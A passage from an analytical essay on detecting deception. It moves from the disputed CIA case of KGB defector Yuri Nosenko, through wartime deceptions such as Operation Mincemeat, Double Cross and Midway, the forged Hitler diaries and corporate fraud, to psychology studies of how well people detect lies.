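*Zamestitel* is the ordinary Russian word for a deputy, but it comes from a verb meaning to take someone's place and can also mean a substitute. Someone who stands in for an absent chief may know much less about the office than a permanent second-in-command. If Nosenko was a deputy only in this sense, his ignorance was not an anomaly.

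Nosenko also often exaggerated his importance. He later admitted that the KGB had never given him any awards and that he had been a captain, not a lieutenant colonel as he had claimed. A boastful man describing a modest job would leave the same gaps as an impostor describing a job he had never held. If the KGB had invented his career, it would have had good reason to choose a post he could describe.

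His claim about his rank is more troubling than his use of *zamestitel*, because he carried a KGB travel document that also described him as a lieutenant colonel. His vanity can explain why he lied, but not why the document gave the same rank. His defenders have to suppose that someone in the office made a mistake or did him a favour. Both are possible, but the document would look the same if the KGB had prepared it to support a cover story.

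### Where the discrepancies came from

Later reviewers attributed the discrepancies to at least six causes. Gordon Stewart, whom Helms's deputy asked to review the case, accepted that many of Nosenko's statements were blatantly false, but thought personal motives, faulty memory and coincidence could explain the gaps and contradictions. He also thought Bagley had written a prosecutor's brief. Hart added errors in the transcripts of the first meetings, mistaken assumptions about how the KGB worked, and the preconceptions of the people judging Nosenko.

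The first three would appear in almost any honest case, though Nosenko may have had more of them than usual. The last three came from the CIA itself. If the analysts are wrong about which KGB department handled tourists, a truthful answer will look like ignorance.

Hart's CIA report *The Monster Plot* (1976) explains why the agency knew so little about the KGB. When Golitsyn defected in December 1961, the CIA had received no up-to-date, high-level information about the KGB since Deriabin's defection nearly eight years earlier. James Angleton's Counterintelligence Staff, among Nosenko's strongest critics, had no Russian linguist to work on either defector. It relied on translations of Nosenko's statements and on conversations with Golitsyn in English, in which he was not fully fluent. However, the Soviet Bloc Division, which did most of the interrogating, had several competent linguists, so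 language problems cannot explain everything.

Some of the anomalies came from claims made about Nosenko, not from his story. A March 1964 memorandum claimed that he had supplied almost no "positive intelligence" (information about Soviet policy and capabilities rather than about spies) and that this alone cast doubt on him. An internal critique later called the claim incorrect and pointed out that nobody had consulted the three people in the clandestine service who were qualified to judge it.

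### Five ways to judge a defector

Heuer thought the two sides disagreed partly because they used different criteria. He identified five, and observed that an analyst's choice among them determined which evidence he examined and possibly the conclusion he reached. That choice depended on the analyst's professional background and which part of the agency he worked in.

The motive approach starts from what the adversary would gain by deceiving. It can help an analyst judge when to be suspicious and what the adversary might want him to believe, but it cannot establish deception, because a hostile service nearly always has some motive. In 1962, the CIA thought the KGB's motive was to protect spies whom Golitsyn's information threatened. In 1964, the suspected motive became to hide something about Oswald, and later to protect a very senior Soviet spy inside the CIA. As the supposed motive grew,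 it could explain almost anything Nosenko did.

The anomalies and inconsistencies approach is the one Jones and Whaley would have recognised. The analyst looks for places where a story conflicts with itself or with what the analyst believes to be true. The approach's value depends on how much the analyst knows about the subject and the honest people who talk about it. In Nosenko's case, the CIA knew too little about the KGB, and its interrogation of him added to the confusion.

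In the litmus test approach, an analyst compares an unproven source with something he already considers certain, such as the testimony of a trusted defector. If the standard is sound, one comparison can settle a case that years of questioning cannot. Angleton and his allies used Golitsyn as their standard. They then used their verdict on Nosenko to test other sources and distrusted those who supported him, so anyone who could have cleared Nosenko lost credibility by trying.

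Nosenko's supporters had trouble with this approach too. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said that Nosenko was genuine, but a few months later Yurchenko returned to the Soviet Union. If Yurchenko was a plant, his endorsement was worthless, or even a reason to suspect Nosenko.

The cost accounting approach compares what the adversary would have given up to carry out a deception with what it could have gained. Solie relied on it heavily. Nosenko had given the FBI leads that it developed into espionage cases, and had supplied leads to KGB agents in other countries. He helped expose Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant who had copied secret documents from a courier vault near Paris, and told the CIA about microphones in the American Embassy in Moscow. In *Conclusions and Comments in the Case of Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (CIA, 1968), Solie concluded that Nosenko was who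 he claimed to be and had held the KGB posts he described.

This is strong evidence if the KGB valued what it lost. Critics replied that Johnson no longer had access to the vault and that Golitsyn had already warned about the microphones. They also had a precedent in Heinz Felfe, a Soviet spy who rose to be deputy chief of West German counterintelligence against the Soviets. Several CIA specialists believed that the KGB had let Felfe catch some of its real operations to advance his career. Hart thought this theory had enough substance to explain its influence. Bagley and his division chief had spent most of their careers in the part of the CIA that the Felfe case had affected most.

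An analyst can still use the KGB's losses as evidence if he sets a limit in advance on what it would sacrifice for a deception. He might decide, for example, that it would give up a retired agent but not ten active ones. The believers in the master plot set no such limit. They took each valuable lead from Nosenko as a sign of how important the deception must be, so they considered him more dangerous the more he helped.

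In the predictive test approach, an analyst works out what should happen next if a hypothesis is true. This approach is the closest of the five to an experiment, and it is the best protection against a theory that can explain everything afterwards. If Nosenko had been protecting a senior spy inside the CIA, a determined search might have found one. The agency searched for years, at one point even suspected its own Director, and damaged the careers of several innocent officers, but it did not find one. Nosenko did not confess either.

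Each failure makes the master plot somewhat less likely, though neither proves much on its own, because a good spy may escape a search and a well-trained man may hold out under interrogation. The failure to find a spy has become stronger evidence with time, since nobody has publicly established that there was such a spy in the CIA of the 1960s, even after the Soviet Union collapsed and some of its officers began to talk.

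Other predictions are less useful than they seem. The CIA's *Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* includes what appears to be a KGB wanted notice for him, which refers to a 1966 bulletin. The KGB would certainly have hunted a real traitor, but it might also have listed a false one to keep the secret from its own officers. The notice is evidence that Nosenko was genuine only to the extent that the KGB was unlikely to take this precaution.

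Heuer thought a complete analysis needed all five approaches because an analyst who left one out would miss evidence. Someone who looks only for anomalies may never ask what the KGB had given up, and an analyst who considers only costs may accept a defector whose career story is impossible. In practice, Nosenko's supporters and critics mostly ignored each other's arguments. Hart, for example, thought the handling of the case had so discredited the critics that he did not need to answer them in detail. Fieldhouse later answered their arguments point by point.

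The five approaches are not independent, because a single mistaken belief about the KGB can create an anomaly, suggest a motive and distort an analyst's estimate of costs. Heuer also did not provide a rule for combining the approaches when their results conflict, so an analyst still has to decide how much each result should count.

### Bagley's reply

Bagley never accepted the verdict, and he renewed the case against Nosenko in *Spy Wars* (Bagley, 2007), forty years after the Thousand Pager. By then he had spoken with almost twenty veterans of Soviet bloc intelligence services. The book includes a KGB veteran's view of Nosenko and an appendix on how, in Bagley's opinion, the CIA created a myth of Nosenko's innocence.

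Bagley was right to attack some of the arguments made in Nosenko's favour. One was that no intelligence service would send a genuine staff officer to the enemy as a false defector, because he knows too much. That may be a good reason to think such operations are rare, but if we treated it as a rule, we would have to clear every KGB officer who ever defected. Hart documented that Nosenko's interrogators were cruel and incompetent, but they could have treated a false defector just as badly, so their conduct is little evidence of whether Nosenko was lying.

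The new witnesses are harder to assess. Former KGB officers may know things that no CIA file contains, but they may also be repeating office gossip or protecting their old service. Other former officers, including the KGB general Oleg Kalugin, have described Nosenko as a genuine traitor. Bagley himself says the KGB will not open its files, so outsiders cannot check either group's memories.

Heuer found innocent explanations for most of the important anomalies, but he did not fully explain Nosenko's story about Oswald. Nosenko could have lied about Oswald without being under KGB control, for instance to make himself more valuable to the Americans when he wanted them to accept him. Even so, the most politically important thing he told them was among the least reliable.

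Westerfield (1995) reprinted Heuer's article in *Inside CIA's Private World* and praised it as a meticulous exercise in logic and evidence. But he thought that clearing Nosenko had contributed to the permanent rejection of Angleton, and eventually to "years of reluctance to suspect even Aldrich Ames". Ames was a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985 and betrayed many of the agency's Soviet agents before his arrest in 1994.

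Westerfield's remark concerns the lesson the CIA drew from the case. The agency could have been right about Nosenko and still drawn the wrong lesson. The search for a spy in the 1960s harmed innocent people and found nobody, but that was a reason to search more carefully, not to think that the CIA could not have a spy. The memory of Nosenko plausibly delayed the discovery of Ames, though it is difficult to say by how much, and the harm from excessive trust should be weighed against the harm that excessive suspicion had done.

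### What one disputed case can establish

The evidence favours Nosenko, mainly because his leads were valuable and the spy he was supposedly protecting was never found, but it falls short of proof. *The CIA's Counter-Intelligence Conundrum* (Dylan, Gioe and Goodman, 2020) uses the case to illustrate how counterintelligence officers can interpret the same facts in contrasting ways.

If Nosenko was genuine, his case shows that a real defector can produce hundreds of discrepancies, including more than a dozen that a careful reviewer considers important. Counting mistakes would then be an unreliable way to catch false defectors. The case would not contradict Jones and Whaley, because their claim is about deceptions and the KGB would not have been carrying one out.

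If Nosenko was a plant, the CIA had the incongruities in its files, as Jones and Whaley would have expected. Later reviewers would then have been wrong to explain them away one at a time, a mistake Heuer had warned about in 1981 and would have made himself. The case would fit the claim that deceptions inevitably leave incongruities, but a single example could not prove it.

One case, however thoroughly studied, cannot show how many discrepancies honest defectors usually produce. Golitsyn was an obvious comparison for Nosenko, since both came from the KGB within a few months of each other, but Angleton obtained exclusive control over Golitsyn, and the Soviet Bloc Division saw little of his raw information. According to Hart, the agency was told early in 1962 that Golitsyn had been diagnosed with a "paranoid personality". It worried that his condition might interrupt the debriefing, but did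 not treat it as a reason to doubt what he said.

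## Deceptions in war and fraud, and who noticed

Outsiders still cannot be sure whether Nosenko was genuine, so his case cannot show where an attempt to catch a deceiver goes wrong. Many wartime deceptions are easier to judge, because the winners captured the losers' files and later published their own. Historians can use both sides' files to ask which of the four steps in detection failed: an incongruity had to exist, reach the target, look different from an innocent anomaly, and be noticed and acted on.

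### Whaley's collection of surprises

Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, tried to collect every case between 1914 and 1968 in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. He searched sixteen wars and found 68 cases. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples, and 53 battles for which he had specific evidence that neither side used deception or achieved surprise.

His tables cover 67 of the 68 strategic cases, since the last came too late to include. Deception and surprise occurred together in 49 of them, surprise occurred without deception in 11, and deception failed to produce surprise in 7. Surprise therefore occurred in 49 of the 56 cases involving deception, or 88%, close to the 91% success rate Heuer took from the same collection.

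According to a CIA summary of the study, the attacker's security measures could explain only four of the 61 strategic surprises. The targets had warnings but often could not tell which were accurate. Attackers postponed almost 44% of the operations that had a planned date, so a spy who correctly reported the planned date often turned out to be wrong. False alarms preceded 17 of the surprises, and in at least five of those cases some of the alarms had been accurate when given. Hans Oster, a German military intelligence officer who warned the Dutch of Hitler's plans in 1939 and 1940, lost credibility this way before his final warning, which proved correct.

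Whaley, who is known for arguing that deceptions can be detected, found that the deceiver nearly always succeeds "regardless of the sophistication of his victim in the same art". He admitted that this conclusion seemed intolerable, and blamed the way analysts worked. They noticed incongruities one at a time and discarded them. When they discovered that some of the enemy's tanks were dummies, for example, they subtracted the dummies from their count of real tanks. Whaley found no instance of anyone plotting the dummies on a map to see what the enemy wanted them to believe.

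Like Heuer's figure, the 88% is probably too high because of how Whaley found his cases. Only six came to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for deception whenever a source reported a surprise. This is a good way to find deceptions that worked, but it would miss many that the enemy ignored or saw through.

Whaley's figures do offer one test of the burden of consistency. If every extra ruse is another thing that has to fit the story, elaborate deceptions should fail more often than simple ones. In one of his tables, which covers both tactical and strategic operations, deception failed to produce surprise in 5 of the 78 operations that used one to four types of ruse and in 1 of the 16 that used five to eight, or about 6% of each group. The second group is very small, and planners who used many ruses probably also had more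 time and staff. Still, Whaley's collection gives no sign that deceptions tended to fail more often when they were more complex.

### Operation Mincemeat

On 30 April 1943, a Spanish fisherman found a man's body floating off Huelva. Papers on the body identified the man as Major William Martin of the Royal Marines, and he carried a briefcase of letters to British commanders in the Mediterranean. One letter implied that the Allies would land in Greece and only pretend to threaten Sicily. A British submarine had put the body in the water as part of a deception, and the Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July.

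The dead man was Glyndwr Michael, a homeless Welshman who had died three months earlier, in January, from swallowing rat poison rather than from drowning. Ewen Montagu, the naval intelligence officer who ran the operation, recalled in *The Man Who Never Was* (1953) that he had asked the pathologist Sir Bernard Spilsbury whether a post-mortem would give the story away. Spilsbury answered that only a pathologist of his own experience would notice, and that Spain did not have one. A sufficiently experienced pathologist could have detected the incongruity, but the planners had chosen a coast where none was likely to examine the body.

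Another flaw was easier to find. In *Operation Mincemeat* (2010), Ben Macintyre reports that the Spanish doctor who examined the body thought it had been in the sea for eight to ten days. A bill in the dead man's pocket placed him in London on 24 April, six days before the fisherman found him. The Germans obtained copies of the letters and a good deal of information about the body, but nobody in Berlin seems to have worried about the dates. They could easily have blamed the difference on warm water or an imprecise doctor, which would have been the correct explanation if the courier had been real.

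German army intelligence vouched for the letters, and Hitler, who already feared a landing in the Balkans, sent an armoured division to Greece. Macintyre raises the possibility that Alexis von Roenne, the officer responsible for the assessment, suspected a trick but endorsed the letters anyway because he opposed Hitler. Neither Jones nor Heuer gave much thought to cases where the target's own analyst notices a deception and keeps quiet.

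Whaley disagreed with some writers who credited the success to the trick's novelty, pointing out that it was a variation on one of the oldest ruses in war. A British officer had dropped a haversack of false papers for the Turks to find before the Third Battle of Gaza in 1917, and the Roman writer Frontinus credited Philip of Macedon with something similar. Knowing this history would have given the Germans a reason to suspect the papers, but not a way to tell whether they were genuine, since armies lose real papers too.

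The operation also involved a deception that failed. The Spanish authorities returned the letters with the seals unbroken, as if nobody had read them, but they had drawn the damp pages out of the envelopes without opening the flaps. Technicians in London examined the returned paper and found signs that somebody had refolded it. The technicians had three advantages that the Germans lacked when they judged Major Martin. They knew exactly what condition the letters had been in, they had a specific question to answer, and decrypted German messages soon gave them an independent check.

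### The Double Cross agents

The British ran their turned agents against Germany for more than four years, which gave the Germans far more material to examine than a single briefcase. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, began on his own in Lisbon, inventing reports while claiming to be in Britain. He told the Germans that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. Anybody who had been to Glasgow would have questioned both the wine and the litre, but the Germans kept him on, and he went to work for the British in 1942.

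Pujol's British controllers were more careful. One of his imaginary sub-agents lived in Liverpool, where he should have seen the convoys gathering for the invasion of North Africa in late 1942. His silence would have been an incongruity, so Pujol reported that the man had fallen ill and died, and the British placed a death notice in a local newspaper. The Germans sent condolences to the imaginary widow.

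Jones, who believed firmly in catching fakes through several channels at once, helped to plan one of the programme's deceptions. In the summer of 1944 the Germans were firing V-1 flying bombs at central London, and most were falling short. They asked their agents to report where and when the bombs landed. Jones suggested that the agents report the locations of real hits in the north-west of the city, but give the times of bombs that had fallen short in the south-east. The Germans would think that those bombs had gone too far, and reduce the range. Any photograph of London would show damage in the places the agents had named.

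The Germans had another source of information that Jones did not control. Some of the bombs carried radio transmitters, and the launching unit could take bearings on the signals to work out roughly where those bombs landed. In his memoir *Most Secret War*, Jones describes captured papers showing that the Germans had noticed that the bearings conflicted with the agents' reports. They decided that the agents were reliable and that something must be wrong with the radio method.

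Here the right people received the conflicting evidence and saw that the radio bearings and the agents' reports could not both be true. Their only mistake was believing the agents. This was understandable, because taking radio bearings on a falling bomb is difficult and the agents had a good record, which the British had built by feeding the Germans years of accurate but harmless information. The Germans needed a second physical measurement rather than two more agents, since the British controlled those as well.

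The agents' most important lie was that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main invasion would come near Calais. Each week without a second landing was evidence against this story, but by Whaley's count, the deceptions held 19 German divisions near Calais until 66 days after D-Day. He estimated that the whole effort occupied only about 2,000 servicemen, many of them part-time.

### Midway

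In the spring of 1942 the Japanese navy planned to seize Midway Island and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to its defence. American codebreakers had worked out about 90% of the plan, and the carriers were waiting when the Japanese arrived. To hide the carriers' position, the Americans sent false radio traffic suggesting that they were still in the south-west Pacific.

Stech and Elsässer list the signs that reached the Japanese before the Battle of Midway. Japanese aircraft had seen American carriers in the south-west Pacific in mid-May but not afterwards, although the radio traffic continued, and there was no obvious reason for carriers to stay there. The Americans shot down every long-range aircraft that tried to scout Midway. They also occupied the remote reef where Japanese seaplanes were to refuel on their way to scout Pearl Harbor. Patrols from Midway began flying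 700 miles out instead of 500, and urgent radio messages increased around Hawaii.

Some Japanese officers noticed. At war games in early May, someone suggested that American carriers might appear on the flank during the attack, but the umpire's ruling prevented any serious planning for it. On 2 June the naval staff estimated that the Americans had discovered the operation and might be preparing an ambush, but the carrier force did not receive that message. The next day, the force itself estimated that no American carriers were nearby. On 4 June it lost three carriers in a few minutes and a fourth later.

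So the failure was at least partly one of communication within the Japanese navy, after its staff had reached the correct conclusion. The detection also came too late to save the plan, though two days' warning might have saved the carriers.

Stech and Elsässer argue that better analysis would have exposed the ambush earlier. They began with a 9% probability that the Americans would be waiting, and fed the evidence into a computer model. The probability of an ambush rose to 70% in May and to 98% by 3 June. They also counted, for each possible American response, how many of eighteen items of evidence favoured it:

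| American response | Items for | Items against | Model's probability by 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, then comes to retake Midway | 8 | 9 | under 2% |
| Surprised, and stays away | 9 | 8 | under 1% |
| Waiting in ambush | 9 | 7 | 98% |

The count is nearly even, but the model gives a probability close to certainty because of how strongly it weighs each item. Stech and Elsässer chose those weights sixty years later, knowing about the ambush. One of the eighteen items is a Japanese scout's report, made on the morning of the battle, that American carriers were within 150 miles. Without it, the count slightly favours the Americans staying away. A Japanese analyst using the same method in May 1942 might have assigned quite different weights, particularly if he had seen American carriers vanish for two weeks at other times without an ambush following.

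Their most convincing suggestion is that the Japanese could have run an experiment in late May by making a realistic feint towards New Guinea or Australia. If the American carriers had really been nearby, they should have reacted. The Americans ran an experiment of this kind. They had Midway report by unencrypted radio that it was short of water, and then intercepted a Japanese message saying that "AF", the code name for the target, was short of water.

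Midway also involved a Japanese deception, which failed. Whaley calls it primitive and writes that poor Japanese security let the Americans see past it. The Americans had read much of the real plan, so they did not need to find an incongruity in the cover story. Deceptions commonly fail this way, and such failures do not support the claim that the story itself must contain a flaw.

### The Hitler diaries

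In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had acquired about sixty volumes of Hitler's diaries, for which it had paid some nine million marks. Konrad Kujau, a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged them. The case is useful because people examined the diaries both before and after the announcement and left good records each time.

Before the announcement, handwriting experts found that sample pages matched other documents supposedly in Hitler's hand, but some of those documents were also by Kujau. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper had vouched for the diaries partly because the archive seemed too large for anyone to have forged it all. The initials on the covers read "FH" instead of "AH", but this did not stop the purchase.

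Within two weeks of the announcement, the West German Federal Archives declared the diaries forgeries. Laboratory tests had found modern synthetic threads in the bindings and, in the paper, a whitening agent that manufacturers did not use until after the war. Historians found that Kujau had copied much of the text from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, including some of the editor's mistakes.

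The copied mistakes are strong evidence of forgery, because a forger who relied on the collection would probably repeat its errors, while Hitler could not have copied them from a book published after his death. The paper is equally strong evidence, because no innocent accident would put a post-war chemical into a wartime notebook. Most of the signs at Midway were much weaker, since they could easily have occurred without an ambush.

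The investigators also had advantages that intelligence services rarely have. The notebooks stayed where they were, Kujau could not alter them, and nobody had to decide anything before the tests were complete. The diaries are a good example of what Jones and Whaley had in mind, but *Stern* had paid for them without discovering the incongruities in the paper.

### What auditors noticed

Managers sometimes have reasons to deceive the auditors who check their company's accounts. In *Detecting deception*, Johnson, Grazioli, Jamal and Berryman (2001) gave 24 partners from international accounting firms material on four real companies to review, without telling them that all four had committed fraud. Many partners failed to detect the manipulation, but a few consistently succeeded.

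The partners all saw the same material, and some of them detected the frauds, so the incongruities must have been available to everyone. The differences arose in the last two steps. In the researchers' account, a successful auditor first notices that a figure is not what he expected. He then forms hypotheses about why, tests them against other figures, and judges whether the problem is large enough to matter for the accounts as a whole. If a company's stock of goods has grown much faster than its sales, for example, the managers may have bought too much, or some of the goods may not exist. The auditor does better if he also asks what the managers want and whether the odd figure helps them get it.

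The researchers built a computer model of this process that reproduced individual auditors' successes and failures. They identified four kinds of error, and correcting these in the model greatly improved its performance. This work was the basis for Stech and Elsässer's list of the ways intelligence analysts fail. An auditor can also suspect a manipulation and then decide it is too small to matter.

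All four companies in the experiment were fraudulent, so a partner who distrusted every set of accounts would have done very well. The published result is therefore little evidence of how often the successful partners would accuse an honest company. That rate matters because most companies an auditor sees are not committing large frauds. A partner who explains away an odd figure is usually right, and he may go years without meeting a case that would teach him otherwise.

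### The frauds nobody finds

The researchers could use those four companies only because somebody had already exposed them, and nearly every study of fraud has the same selection problem. If we found a flaw in each of a hundred exposed frauds, we would still not know whether frauds without detectable flaws exist, or how many there are, because they would not be among the hundred.

War is slightly better in this respect, because some deceptions become known even though the target never detected them. Masterman published his report on the double agents, and Montagu wrote a book. McPherson retells a more recent example from the memoir of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iraqi intelligence recruited an American officer who was really working for the Americans, and he passed on false plans that helped to keep Iraqi divisions facing north. We know of these deceptions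 because the deceivers were proud of them. This creates a different bias, since services have less reason to publish their failures or the methods they still use.

Successful fraudsters have no reason to reveal their frauds, so economists have to estimate the hidden cases indirectly. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in late 2001 after an accounting scandal, and Andersen went out of business the following year. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine them closely. Investors, journalists and regulators were also suspicious of these companies.

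The economists compared how often frauds that had begun before the collapse came to light at former Andersen clients and at other large companies. For example, suppose each group contains 900 companies and one in ten was committing fraud, so there are 90 frauds in each group. If the extra scrutiny exposes all 90 among the former Andersen clients, and ordinary scrutiny exposes 30 in the other group, then ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three.

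"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that one in three corporate frauds is detected in normal times. Combining that rate with the number of frauds that come to light, it concludes that on average about 10% of large American public companies are committing securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. It puts the cost at 1.6% of the value of company shares each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

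The result depends on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. The economists argue, with support from earlier research, that Andersen's auditing was not unusually bad, despite Enron. The estimate is sensitive to this assumption. If Andersen's clients had been twice as likely to commit fraud, the same figures would imply that ordinary scrutiny finds two frauds in three.

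They also assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, which is almost certainly false. Dropping this assumption strengthens their conclusion. If the new auditors and everyone else found 80% of the frauds, ordinary scrutiny would find about 27% instead of 33%. The economists therefore present their figure as a lower bound on the share of fraud that goes undetected. The estimate could also be biased in the other direction, because people looking for fraud may label honest errors as fraud.

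The estimate is good evidence that detection depends on how hard people look. Many frauds that had survived ordinary audits came to light within a couple of years once others examined the companies more closely, so they must have left something to find. But the method cannot count frauds that also survived the extra scrutiny. Assuming that the scrutiny caught every fraud at these companies means assuming something even stronger than the inevitability claim, so the study cannot test that claim.

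People also do not always expose frauds by finding mistakes in the accounts. An employee who watched a colleague invent an invoice can report it without noticing anything wrong with the invoice itself. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), an earlier paper by the same economists, studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator, 7%.

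### What hindsight adds

The evidence that incongruities exist is strongest for large deceptions that use several channels and last for weeks or years. The Germans could have discovered that Pujol was not in Glasgow, and the Japanese that the carriers were not where the radio signals came from. In these cases the flaws also reached the target, so detection failed at a later stage. The evidence is much weaker for small deceptions, such as a single false ledger entry or one lie about an intention, because researchers seldom hear about them unless someone confesses.

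Knowing the answer also makes flaws look more obvious than they were. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had received many warnings of the Japanese attack, but that no one could separate them from the many irrelevant reports until afterwards. Whaley called this a counsel of despair. He thought deception rather than confusion explained most strategic surprises, including Pearl Harbor, and that analysts could learn to see through it by reasoning forward from the evidence, as detectives do. He pointed out that he had found the deceptions in his collection without classified files, before the British and American governments began to release their wartime records.

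That is impressive, but it does not answer Wohlstetter. Whaley did not know how each surprise had come about, but he knew it had happened, so he knew which weeks to study and which reports had turned out to be true. An intelligence officer in 1942 had to judge every week as it came, including the weeks when ships disappeared from view and nothing followed.

Someone could measure the effect of hindsight by counting how often the same signs appear in periods without deception. Whaley's files included 53 ordinary battles that might have served this purpose, and he did count false alarms in them. False alarms preceded 3 of 61 operations without surprise and 17 of 102 with it. An intelligence officer could not have made much use of that difference, since 85 of the 102 surprises came with no earlier false alarm.

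## Experiments on whether liars give themselves away

Historians seldom know how often a suspicious sign appears when nobody is deceiving anyone. Psychologists can measure this in experiments, because they know who is lying. Most of their work concerns tells, the incongruities in a deceiver's own behaviour, such as a change of voice or wording. If tells were reliable, an interrogator could catch a false defector by watching and listening to him, without any outside records.

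### The leakage idea

Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen set out the modern theory of tells in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969). They focused on lies with high stakes and strong emotion. Someone telling such a lie has to hide the feelings he is lying about, and also the guilt, anxiety or shame that lying causes. Ekman and Friesen thought that some of this feeling would escape through his body, and called this "leakage".

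They also predicted that leakage would be greatest in the legs and feet, less in the hands, and least in the face. A person can feel his own expressions fairly well, and other people react to them, so he learns to control his face. He gets much less feedback about his legs and feet, and has less reason to control them.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) reviews experiments in which people watched silent video and judged whether the speaker was lying. Judges could not tell lies from truths when they saw only the speaker's face or only the body, and with the body alone they did slightly worse than guessing. They may just have looked at the wrong things, so researchers also measured the speakers' behaviour directly.

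### How liars differ from honest people

In *Cues to Deception*, Bella DePaulo and colleagues (2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how much liars and honest people differ on 158 behaviours. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. Among the 88 behaviours with at least three estimates, the median difference was 0.10. If a behaviour follows a bell curve in both groups, a difference of 0.10 lets someone relying on that behaviour alone classify speakers correctly at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

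| Behaviour | Liars compared with honest people | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming cooperative | −0.66 | 3 |
| Amount of detail | −0.30 | 24 |
| Seeming nervous or tense | +0.27 | 16 |
| Plausibility of the story | −0.23 | 9 |
| Pitch of the voice | +0.21 | 12 |
| Foot and leg movements | −0.09 | 28 |
| Eye contact | +0.01 | 32 |

Liars looked people in the eye as much as honest speakers did, and if anything moved their feet and legs slightly less. The better cues were mostly in what liars said. They gave fewer details and told less plausible stories. In a handful of studies, they also corrected themselves less often and were less likely to admit that they had forgotten something. An interrogator who treats every correction as a sign of lying may therefore suspect honest people.

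The largest difference in the table rests on only three estimates, while the cue with the most estimates shows no difference. Timothy Luke's *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) argues that this kind of pattern is to be expected if many of the published effects were inflated. His simulations suggested that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates could have greatly exaggerated the differences found for many cues.

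Suppose a cue really differs between liars and honest people by 0.10 standard deviations, and a researcher compares twenty of each. The result will be statistically significant only if the observed difference is at least 0.64, more than six times the true one. Nearly one in five of the significant results will also point the wrong way. If only the significant results are published, readers will see large differences that contradict one another.

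Timothy Levine, a communication researcher and a leading critic of the search for cues to deception, calls this research "a poster child" for social science findings that fail to replicate. He considers the number of details probably the best documented cue, but liars give fewer details only on average, and a person who gives few may be lying or may be tired, shy or bored.

### How well people judge

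Bond and DePaulo combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. On average they were right 54% of the time. Accuracy varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points after removing variation due to chance.

Judges correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. They therefore mistook 39% of the truths for lies, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one (47/39). Suppose 1 defector in 100 is false and an interrogator is as accurate as these judges. If the interrogator thinks a particular man is lying, the probability that the man is false rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If the interrogator believes him, it falls to a little under 0.9%.

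Science News' *Lie defectives* reports another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which found that verdicts depended more on the speaker than on the judge. Some people look honest and others look dishonest, whether or not they are telling the truth. Judges believed liars who seemed credible more often than honest people who did not. Asking more people to watch the same interview would therefore help less than it seems. If twenty interrogators all distrust a man because he looks shifty, they are relying on the same piece of evidence.

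Levine's truth-default theory (2014) explains why judges miss so many lies. People normally assume that others are honest, and usually don't consider that someone might be lying until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from somebody else. Levine thinks this default is sensible because most people are honest most of the time. When he and two colleagues surveyed a thousand Americans in 2010, about 60% said they had told no lies in the previous day, and about 5% accounted for nearly half of the reported lies.

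He also suggests that accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people are very bad liars. The figures fit this explanation reasonably well. Suppose everybody catches one liar in seven, and judges call 39% of the remaining speakers liars whether or not they are lying. Judges would then catch about 47% of the lies, as they did in these studies. On this account, the other six liars leave no tell that an ordinary observer can use.

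### Poor judges or weak cues

People hold mistaken beliefs about how liars behave. In a survey of 58 countries, respondents in 51 mentioned averted eyes more often than any other sign of lying. Such beliefs may explain why people fail to detect lies, in which case better training might help.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested this explanation with a method that the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for studying judgement. It divides accuracy into three parts: how well the available cues predict lying, how consistently judges use cues, and how well the cues they use match the ones that predict lying. Each part is a correlation, with 1 as its maximum, and accuracy is roughly their product:

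0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match of 0.93 is very high. The judges gave little weight to averted eyes, despite what people say about them. They distrusted speakers who seemed uncertain or whose stories were implausible and short of detail, and liars do broadly differ from honest people in these ways. Hartwig and Bond inferred the 0.93 from the other figures, and under less convenient assumptions it might be between 0.73 and 0.86, but the lower values make little difference to the conclusion. Raising the match from 0.93 to a perfect 1 would increase accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23.

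Accuracy is low because behavioural cues predict lying only weakly, with a correlation of 0.36. In studies of human judgement on other subjects, cues predict the answer with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues to lying were that strong, the same judges using them in the same way would make judgements that correlated with the truth at about 0.47. With the actual cues, even a perfect judge of behaviour would be limited to 0.36, which corresponds to being right about 65% of the time when half the speakers are lying.

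Bond and DePaulo found twenty comparisons in which police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and other presumed experts judged the same statements as ordinary people. The experts were no better at telling lies from truths.

More recent experiments suggest that untrained judges are less accurate than they could be because they try to use too many cues. *The Use-the-Best Heuristic Facilitates Deception Detection* (Verschuere et al., 2023) reports nine studies with statements on paper, on video and in live interviews. People free to use any cue performed at about chance. When the researchers told them to consider only how detailed the account was, they were right in 59% to 79% of cases, depending on the study.

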